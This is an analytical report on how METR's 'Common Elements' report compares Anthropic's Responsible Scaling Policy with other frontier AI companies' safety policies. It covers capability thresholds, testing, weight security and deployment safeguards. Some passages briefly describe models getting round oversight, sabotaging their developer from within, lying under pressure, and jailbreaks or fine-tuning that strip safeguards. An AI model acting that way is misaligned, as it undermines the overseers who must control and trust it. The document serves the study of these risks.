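# How METR's "Common Elements" report compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with other companies' policies

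## What METR's report compares and how it does so

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks from their own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has revised the report three times. One of the documents is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The report names the components that the policies share, quotes each company's passages on them, and lists which policies have which component. It does not grade the RSP or rank it against the others. In the latest edition, Anthropic's policy and five others have every component METR looks for.

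### Where these policies come from

A frontier safety policy is a company's published protocol for testing its most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. In most of these policies, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic science training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, or comes close, the company must apply stronger protections. These might be filters on what users can get out of the model, or tighter security around the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The level of ability at which stronger protections are required is called a capability threshold.

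In the March 2025 edition, METR writes that it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023 and that the first pilot was in September of that year. The pilot was Anthropic's RSP v1.0, which took effect on September 19. This is METR's account of its own role, and it covers only the concept, not the wording of the RSP.

METR has since stayed close to the companies, offering support to developers who are exploring a policy of this kind and writing example drafts, which it labels as illustrative only. So METR has a stake in companies having the policies it compares. This matters less because METR doesn't grade the policies, but it does choose the excerpts and decide which policies count as having a component.

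Most of the policies exist because of a summit. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary. Each signatory promised to do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated;
- explain how its safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds;
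- lay down what it will do if a model meets or exceeds them, up to not developing or deploying the model at all.

Only three companies had detailed policies by then: Anthropic, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. By March 2025, four more companies had signed the commitments and METR counted twelve published policies. The nine new policies came from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati technology group G42, Magic, which builds coding models, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses. IBM and Samsung had also published documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but METR mentions these only in a footnote and doesn't include them in the twelve.

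### Four editions, four versions of the RSP

METR put out the first edition on August 29, 2024. Each edition since has quoted a different version of the RSP.

| Edition | Policies | Elements | RSP version quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 3 | 8 | v1.0 |
| November 2024 | 3 | 8 | v2.0 |
| March 2025 | 12 | 9 | v2.1 (inferred) |
| December 2025 | 12 | 9 | v2.2 |

When the August 2024 edition came out, v1.0 was the only version of the RSP. The November edition links to a copy of the RSP dated October 15, 2024, the day v2.0 took effect. The March 2025 edition doesn't name a version, but it almost certainly used v2.1, because its excerpts include a threshold that Anthropic first added in that version. The threshold, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), concerns models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. The timing is tight, since v2.1 took effect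 on March 31, the last day of the month on METR's cover.

When Anthropic revises the RSP, the material METR compares can change even if METR's headings stay the same. In August 2024, under the heading "Covered Threat Models", METR quoted Anthropic on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards that Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Three months later, METR quoted Anthropic under that heading on "Capability Thresholds" and the "Required Safeguards" attached to each, while the OpenAI and Google DeepMind passages were unchanged.

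METR published the December edition on December 9, 2025, and seems not to have published a later one as of early November 2026. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that METR compared. RSP v3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026, followed by v3.1 on April 2, v3.2 on April 29, v3.3 on May 26 and v3.4 on July 8. Anthropic is considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

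The comparison is limited because METR's December edition covers v2.2 of the RSP, and later versions differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the text of v3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The earlier versions did not make this division, so a reader who wants to apply METR's findings to the policy in force has to check them against the newer text.

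### How METR builds the comparison

METR covers each element in much the same way. It starts with a definition of one or two sentences and adds background where the topic needs it. Under biological weapons, for instance, it describes what current models can already do and which organisations have tested them. It then quotes the policies company by company, mostly with page numbers, and adds almost no commentary, so readers have to make the comparisons themselves.

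In March 2025, with twelve policies to cover, METR added a table showing which policies contain each element. Such a table would have been pointless in 2024, when the report listed only elements that all three policies shared. METR also added a table of the dangers each policy covers, in which Anthropic's entry includes CBRN weapons and automated AI research but not cyberattacks.

These are the nine elements as METR defined them in March 2025, with the number of policies, out of twelve, in which METR found each at that date:

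| Element | What METR looks for | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures to prevent unauthorised use of a model's dangerous abilities | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment plans | Commitments to stop deploying if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready | 8 |
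| Conditions for halting development plans | Commitments to stop developing in the same situation | 7 |
| Full capability elicitation | Intentions to test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Intentions to set up internal and external oversight | 10 |
| Updating policies over time | Intentions to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so | 12 |

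METR listed eight elements in 2024 and nine in 2025, because it split the single element on halting development and deployment into two. The split is useful because a joint heading would have hidden some differences between policies. METR found conditions only for halting deployment in Amazon's and Naver's policies, and only for halting development in Magic's.

METR's definitions call for "commitments" for the two halting elements, but only "intentions" for elicitation, accountability and updating. A company can therefore be counted as having those last elements if it has only stated a plan.

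METR warns that each policy is unique despite the common elements, and it identifies four as different in kind. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophic risk. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, meaning scores on standard tests, to assess their models. The December edition singles out the same four companies. Anthropic is not among them, as one would expect, since its RSP helped to define this type of policy.

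In a footnote to the March edition, METR adds that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. That may be part of why METR doesn't score the policies, since any score would have to assume such a level. On the web page where it indexes the policies, METR also warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement, and says it aims to enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

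*Common Elements* refrains from judging Anthropic because of the kind of document it is, not because METR is generally reluctant to do so. METR reviewed several of the company's risk reports in 2026 and disagreed with part of one in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

### What the presence table adds up to

METR gives totals for each element but not for each company. The company totals below come from counting how often each company appears in the table, first in the March 2025 edition and then in the December one.

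| Company | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 |
| G42 | 9 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 9 |
| Meta | 8 | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 |
| Magic | 7 | 7 |
| xAI | 5 | 6 |
| Nvidia | 3 | 5 |
| Naver | 5 | 5 |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 |

It is tempting to read this as a league table with Anthropic at the top. There are several reasons not to.

The biggest limitation of the comparison is that METR drew up its list of components in 2024 from what three policies had in common, and the RSP was one of the three. In March 2025, METR checked whether nine further policies had the same components. The method therefore made it close to guaranteed that the RSP would have all nine components. The result is still a little informative, because Anthropic issued three new versions of the RSP between the report's first and last editions without dropping any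 of the components. The results for G42, Microsoft and Meta are more informative, because METR did not have their policies when it made the list, and all three policies cover everything on it.

METR notes that Cohere's framework is about risks to Cohere's enterprise customers. In March it was at the bottom of the comparison, with only weight security, accountability and a plan for updates from the list. That is a poor result if one wants a policy on catastrophic risk, but it is weak evidence about how well Cohere handles the risks it set out to handle.

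METR's table shows whether a policy has an element, but not how the policies' versions of it differ. METR counted both Anthropic and xAI as having capability thresholds in March 2025. Anthropic's threshold for helping novices with CBRN weapons came with a way of assessing it, which was to compare what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. xAI's document was a draft. In the passage METR quotes, the company "intend[s] to utilize benchmarks" and lists dangerous abilities that such benchmarks "could be used" to measure. Microsoft's thresholds, which METR also counts, are qualitative, and Microsoft says this gives it flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing.

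The problem is easier to see in the RSP's own history, where one company's policy changes over time. In v2.0, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality work. In v2.2, it narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, its stricter set of rules for protecting model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state, but v2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Both changes altered Anthropic's commitments, yet its entries in "Common Elements" for evaluation timing and weight security stayed the same.

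A plain count also gives every element the same weight. All twelve companies had a plan for updating their policy in March 2025, so each scored at least one. Only seven had conditions for halting development, arguably the most demanding promise on the list, but having them adds no more to a company's total than having a plan for updates.

Changes between the two editions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Five entries were new in December, two for Nvidia and one each for Meta, xAI and Cohere. Only Meta's can be identified from the totals. The one element METR had not found in Meta's policy in March was the timing and frequency of evaluations, so it must have found that element by December. A higher total could mean that a company rewrote its policy or that METR read the same kind of passage more generously the second time. Readers need the excerpts to find out what any of these policies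 requires and how the RSP differs from the other five with all nine elements.

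## Which dangers each policy covers and when models are tested

METR sorted the dangers under four headings in its August 2024 edition: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other servers, runs the copies and earns the money to pay for them. METR quoted OpenAI and Google DeepMind under all four headings, but quoted RSP v1.0 only under biological weapons and autonomous replication.

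Anthropic's criterion for biological weapons was whether access to a model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Its criterion for autonomous replication was a 50% success rate across the tasks listed in an appendix.

METR chose what to quote, so a policy may include a threshold that the report doesn't excerpt. Anthropic's RSP did lack a threshold for AI research until v2.0, according to its changelog. On cyberattacks, Anthropic wrote in v1.0 only that it expected to work with cyber experts on threat models and tests "in the near future". The other two companies were already fairly specific. A model would reach OpenAI's Medium level for cyber if, for example, it made attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. It would reach Google DeepMind's first level for AI research if it could, for example, triple the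 pace of algorithmic progress at a leading lab.

In v2.0 Anthropic turned the 50% threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not make those safeguards compulsory. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought this degree of autonomy called for ASL-3. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had already swapped the listed tasks for others in its latest tests without first updating the policy, which arguably required it to do so. A precise test is easy to check but goes out of date quickly, and Anthropic's later thresholds are mostly less precise. By December 2025, Magic was the only company METR quoted as having a threshold for autonomous replication.

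### The thresholds in December 2025

The table paraphrases the thresholds that METR quotes from RSP v2.2, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | **CBRN-3:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. **CBRN-4:** substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. **Critical:** lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human | **Uplift 1:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
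| Cyberattack | No threshold | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. **Critical:** does so against many hardened critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal | **Uplift 1:** helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
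| Automated AI research | **AI R&D-4:** fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. **AI R&D-5:** dramatically accelerates effective scaling | **High:** is worth a very capable mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher. **Critical:** outdoes human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | **Acceleration 1:** has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. **Automation 1:** can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |

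Of these thresholds, OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is the easiest for an outsider to check. One of its two criteria is that a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. Outsiders can roughly estimate the pace from public release dates, but those dates don't show when development began, and someone still has to decide what counts as a generation.

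AI R&D-4 is defined by a specific job, but only Anthropic knows what its entry-level researchers do. Even Anthropic has found the threshold hard to apply. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". AI R&D-5 is vaguer still, because METR's excerpt gives no figure for "dramatic".

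The weapons thresholds depend on words like "significantly" and "meaningfully", so no outsider could say exactly where they fall. But most of them come with a baseline, so an experiment can compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the older tools. OpenAI's baseline for its High level is the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's for CBRN-3, in the March edition, is the online resources of 2023. These baselines are fixed, but Amazon measures against whatever research and tools are publicly available, so its threshold rises as public tools improve. A company using a moving baseline could release a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than what was already available, without ever crossing the threshold.

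CBRN-4 is harder to test. In the wording METR quoted in March 2025, Anthropic defined it as the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Few people outside governments can know what a state-backed team like that can do.

Google DeepMind's levels are probably the hardest of the three to check, because the company gives no figures for "severe scale" or "substantially". Its wording in the March edition was firmer, defining the cyber uplift level as cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more compared with using 2024 AI tools.

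A numerical threshold isn't necessarily a good one, though. xAI will deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate is below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone with the benchmark and access to the model could check this, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

### Whether the RSP covers cyberattack

METR's December edition is inconsistent about whether Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks. In the text, METR describes Anthropic as the only company that treats them as a danger its policy may add in future, but in the table of covered dangers it lists "Cyber Operations" for RSP v2.2 without qualification.

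The RSP's wording explains how both could happen. Separately from its thresholds, Anthropic lists capabilities that need "significant investigation" and may call for safeguards stronger than ASL-2. The only one listed is cyber operations, meaning the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about). Anthropic commits to testing for this ability before or after release, engaging with experts, and recording notable results. It will also consider limiting who can use such models, or releasing them in stages. But it sets no level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic therefore covers cyberattacks only if testing for a danger counts as covering it, even without a threshold.

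METR quoted the same passage in March but left cyber out of that table, and it added cyber in December without giving a reason. The December table is also inconsistent, because OpenAI's entry omits its "Research Categories", a similar list of areas that OpenAI thinks need more work, including autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats. By the same standard, Anthropic's entry should omit cyber. METR's sentence about Anthropic is more reliable than its table.

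Anthropic gives two reasons for not setting a fixed threshold. The right level and the right safeguards were "not clear at present", and by the time models had the ability, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the ability too. The second reason has some merit, since a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them.

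OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty and set cyber thresholds anyway, as did Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Magic put numbers on part of its threshold, such as a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Like Anthropic, xAI has no cyber threshold in METR's excerpts. It relies on its models refusing requests, on the grounds that outside assessors found them less able than a human professional. A company can revise a threshold that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did with autonomous replication. Without a threshold, it may have to decide how much ability is too much when it already has a finished model it wants to release.

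### Manipulation and misalignment

Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, on which METR quotes nothing from the RSP. Harmful manipulation means that a model can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Misalignment means that the model itself might work against human control. At Google DeepMind's first misalignment level, a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. At the second level, the company can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and the misalignment levels "illustrative".

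The RSP at this point partly addressed misalignment. If a model had crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had mitigated them. But that duty depended on the model's skill at research, so a model that was good at deception and poor at research would not have triggered it.

### When a model must be tested

In 2024 all three companies tied testing to effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that doubles the computation and makes its training methods twice as efficient raises effective compute fourfold. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

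The policies METR quoted that August set different triggers for testing. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test after every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). METR says all three policies also required tests at regular intervals, but the OpenAI excerpt promises only to test "continually" and gives no interval.

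If a model had three times the effective compute of the last one tested, the 2024 policies required OpenAI to test it immediately, because OpenAI's threshold was a twofold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could wait until three months had passed.

By December 2025, Anthropic's rule required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to have one, or when six months of improvements had accumulated since then. A model with three times the effective compute would get only a preliminary check, unless six months had passed or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the RSP's design and implementation, ordered a comprehensive assessment. Smaller increases would still add up. If Anthropic then trained a second model with three times the effective compute of this one, the second model would need a comprehensive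 assessment because it would have nine times the effective compute of the last model that had one.

The OpenAI excerpt in the December edition contains no multiple. The Preparedness Framework applies to any new deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address, and OpenAI gives every frontier model it plans to release as an example. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model at its first external release. Both companies would therefore normally look at the threefold model because it was new, while Anthropic could skip the full assessment.

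The comparison is different for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's trigger for testing applied whether or not it planned a release. OpenAI's examples of when to test are mostly deployments, although they include powerful agents used only internally. OpenAI may also choose a stage of development at which to test a model if it expects severe risk before release.

Anthropic originally paired its fourfold trigger with a sixfold safety buffer, which meant that tests should flag a model before its effective compute came within a factor of six of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. In v2.0 Anthropic dropped the buffer, because the science of testing was too immature to predict its size confidently, and asked instead for informal estimates of the effect of further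 scaling. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its latest round of testing had finished three days after the three-month deadline.

### Bringing out what a model can do

A test can miss a dangerous ability if the model refuses to answer or if the testers use it less skilfully than an attacker would. Testers try to avoid this through capability elicitation, which can include training the model not to refuse, improving their prompts, or adding scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks).

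In the policies that METR's December report quotes, Anthropic and OpenAI both give details on how to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. Anthropic requires tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability. At minimum, it also requires fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. OpenAI requires tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolding available. Google DeepMind's passage is much less detailed. The company "seek[s] to equip" models with appropriate scaffolding and other aids, and METR quotes nothing from its policy about refusals.

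Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in which attacker they have in mind. Anthropic assumes that someone may steal the model weights, so it always fine-tunes the model when testing, as a thief could. OpenAI adjusts its testing to the access it expects people to have, and says it would fine-tune if it planned to release the weights. Anthropic's assumption is more cautious, because a company does not choose whether someone steals its model.

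OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about what a test proves, and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic's standard in v2.2 is to demonstrate that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers cannot get sufficiently useful results. This is hard to show, and Anthropic had written in v1.0 that nobody could truly establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

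Anthropic's practice has also fallen short of its policy. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests under v1.0 had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities.

### What changed from v3.0 onwards

Earlier versions of the RSP had a chapter on preliminary and comprehensive testing and an appendix of detailed thresholds, as Anthropic's contents list from that period shows. In v3.0 Anthropic dropped both and introduced Risk Reports, in which it publishes its assessment of the dangers its models pose.

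In v3.4 Anthropic has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** This keeps most of CBRN-3's wording but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **New chemical or biological weapons.** The model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. CBRN-4 had been about state programmes.
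- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** The company relies heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research in key domains.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

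Anthropic now covers misalignment as a separate risk, which brings its policy closer to Google DeepMind's. It still has no threshold for manipulation or cyberattacks. Anthropic had planned to settle the cyber threshold in a later version of the RSP, but v3.4 does not contain one and no longer lists capabilities under investigation.

Anthropic now defines its research threshold more numerically, as a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A doubling is a lower threshold than the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, though the two companies measure from different baselines.

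Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since v3.0. In v3.1 it clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. In v3.4 it added that the speed-up criterion is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. AI could therefore account for a large share of progress without meeting this criterion, as long as something else, such as a shortage of computing power, was holding back overall progress.

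Anthropic has dropped the effective-compute trigger and the six-month rule. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. No numerical threshold now applies to the model with three times the effective compute, so Anthropic decides whether the difference is significant. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

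On elicitation, Anthropic now promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. Its v3.4 policy has no counterpart to the rules about removing safety training and fine-tuning the model before a test. Anthropic must document its tests and their results in each Risk Report, so readers will have to look there to find out how hard its testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

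## Weight security, deployment safeguards and halting conditions

Four of METR's elements cover what a company does once a model crosses a capability threshold: weight security, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic and five other companies include all four, but their commitments differ a great deal.

### Protecting the model weights

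In August 2024, METR quoted a short passage on security from RSP v1.0. In it, Anthropic aimed to harden security for its existing models against opportunistic attackers. For ASL-3, it wanted non-state attackers to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and advanced attackers such as states to be unable to steal them "without significant expense".

By v2.2, METR was quoting most of a page. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic had to meet four criteria:

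- **Threat modelling:** work out who might attack, what they would go for and how, with the help of guides such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.
- **Security frameworks:** follow industry standards and extend them where necessary.
- **Audits:** plan independent checks of the security programme, including attacks by expert testers.
- **Third-party environments:** document how models that run on a partner's systems meet the same criteria.

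The passage is longer, but according to Anthropic's changelog, v2.0 made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive by replacing detailed technical measures with the outcomes that safeguards had to achieve. One of the few numbers left, which METR's excerpt omits, is an estimate that security and related work would take up 5–10% of employees.

METR's excerpt also ends just before the list of attackers that the standard does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new kinds of attack or by recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop zero-day attacks. Anthropic's reason is that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. That is plausible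 for a threshold about helping novices, since a state that can mount such an attack can probably also hire biologists.

The exclusion of insiders is harder to defend. METR's excerpt lists "internal employees" as in scope but omits Anthropic's footnote to those words, which limits the scope to employees without access to the systems that process the weights. Employees who have access, or can request it for a limited time, count as "sophisticated" insiders and are out of scope. Readers of METR's report therefore can't learn that the standard leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights.

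Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The danger behind CBRN-3 is that large numbers of people get an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and adds that few employees could steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, the danger is mostly that AI systems sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft. The argument about CBRN-3 is the weaker of the two, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

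The timing also counts against Anthropic. It narrowed the standard in May 2025, the same month it published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and first put the standard into effect, with Claude Opus 4. Its reasons may be sincere, but they would have applied just as well when it wrote the standard.

Google DeepMind ties its security to a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop: amateurs at level 1, professional hackers looking for easy targets at level 2, cybercrime groups and insiders at level 3, the most capable states' routine operations at level 4, and those states' top-priority operations at level 5. The table uses METR's December excerpts to compare what five companies require for a model that helps novices make biological weapons.

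| Company | Attackers the security should stop | How the company describes its measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (v2.2) | Most non-state groups, untargeted state programmes, staff without access to the weights | Four criteria |
| Google DeepMind | Those at RAND's level 2 | A recommended level; it expects the concrete measures to evolve |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Examples such as encrypted weights and restricted access |
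| OpenAI | None named | Six required practices |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | None given |

The ASL-3 Security Standard falls roughly between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's scale, because it covers organised crime but not insiders with access. That makes it somewhat stricter than Google DeepMind's recommendation for this danger. Of the five companies, only Microsoft has quoted text that covers insiders without an exception.

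OpenAI's six practices include access management, supply-chain security and auditing, but METR quotes only their headings, so its readers can't tell how demanding they are. xAI makes the boldest claim of the five, that its security is already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor. Taken literally, that would include the ten or so groups that Anthropic excludes. xAI offers no criteria for checking the claim. It also protects against distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic had dropped a commitment on distillation from its ASL-2 standard in v2.0 because it considered models at that level not yet dangerous enough to need it.

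For more dangerous models, the companies mostly describe what they intend to do. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 to require ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states, but v2.2 doesn't set out what that involves. OpenAI planned to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Microsoft goes a little further and lists likely measures, such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network holding the weights. The weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, so a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft.

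Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that can replace its research teams. But it says the whole field must adopt level 4 together. Anthropic did not attach this condition to ASL-4 in 2025, though it adopted similar reasoning in 2026.

### Safeguards on a deployed model

Under v2.2, a model that crossed CBRN-3 also needed the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, for which Anthropic had to:

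1. map out the ways in which someone could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe;
2. build several layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses;
3. show through red-teaming (simulated attacks) that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously useful help consistently;
4. find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in danger;
5. decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within accepted limits, and review it regularly;
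6. set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, backed by other controls;
7. document how models on a partner's systems meet the same criteria.

Red-teaming is the most demanding of these, but Anthropic didn't set a pass mark for it. It argued that the right mark would depend on factors such as how well it monitors the model and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. It also warned that a model might be unable to pass if Anthropic released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation, because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards. In practice, the standard nearly rules out publishing the weights of a model above CBRN-3. Google DeepMind leaves that option open if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

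OpenAI sets its requirements for each deployment rather than working from a fixed list. It identifies the plausible ways severe harm could occur, chooses safeguards against each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. OpenAI therefore commits to setting a pass mark, which Anthropic's criteria don't require for red-teaming. However, it sets the mark separately for each deployment, and METR's excerpt contains no examples.

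Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a deployment is safe enough. It develops safeguards, tests them against attack, and explains in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the case before an external release. For models that can accelerate AI research, it must also approve the case before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind may revise the case if monitoring after release finds new evidence.

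Anthropic's approach is close to this. It had to write a report arguing that it met the ASL-3 standards, and it says that safety cases inspired its revised procedures in v2.0. But v2.2 specifies in advance what the argument has to cover, so an outsider could at least notice if Anthropic had left out a topic such as trusted users. Under all three policies, the company itself decides whether the argument is good enough.

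xAI does give a number. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. That is easy to measure, but it isn't a strong guarantee against a persistent attacker. If each question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 20 of them would get at least one answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer may not be much use, but Anthropic's criterion is closer to the actual danger because it concerns what a determined attacker can obtain.

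### When a model is dangerous before its security is ready

Suppose a company finishes training a model and finds that it gives novices real help in making a known biological weapon. The model's output filters are ready, but the security around its weights is not. Assume the model exceeds the relevant threshold in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon.

Under v2.2, Anthropic could neither deploy the model nor keep it in storage as it was. It could first try an interim measure that gave the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic committed to deleting the weights, though it expected that this would "rarely be necessary". METR's excerpt leaves out that expectation.

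Anthropic also promised not to train other models of comparable or greater ability until the security was in place. It would monitor each new model during pretraining, the first main stage of training, and pause once the model's effective compute equalled that of the dangerous one. The pause depended only on security, so Anthropic could have kept training more capable models without deploying them if the security had been ready but the filters had not.

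For OpenAI, the same model would be at the High level. OpenAI says it won't deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and that it requires "appropriate security controls" during development. An internal advisory group can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend others, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept any residual risk. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI commits to halting development only at the Critical level, which this model has not reached. OpenAI could therefore keep developing it while working on security.

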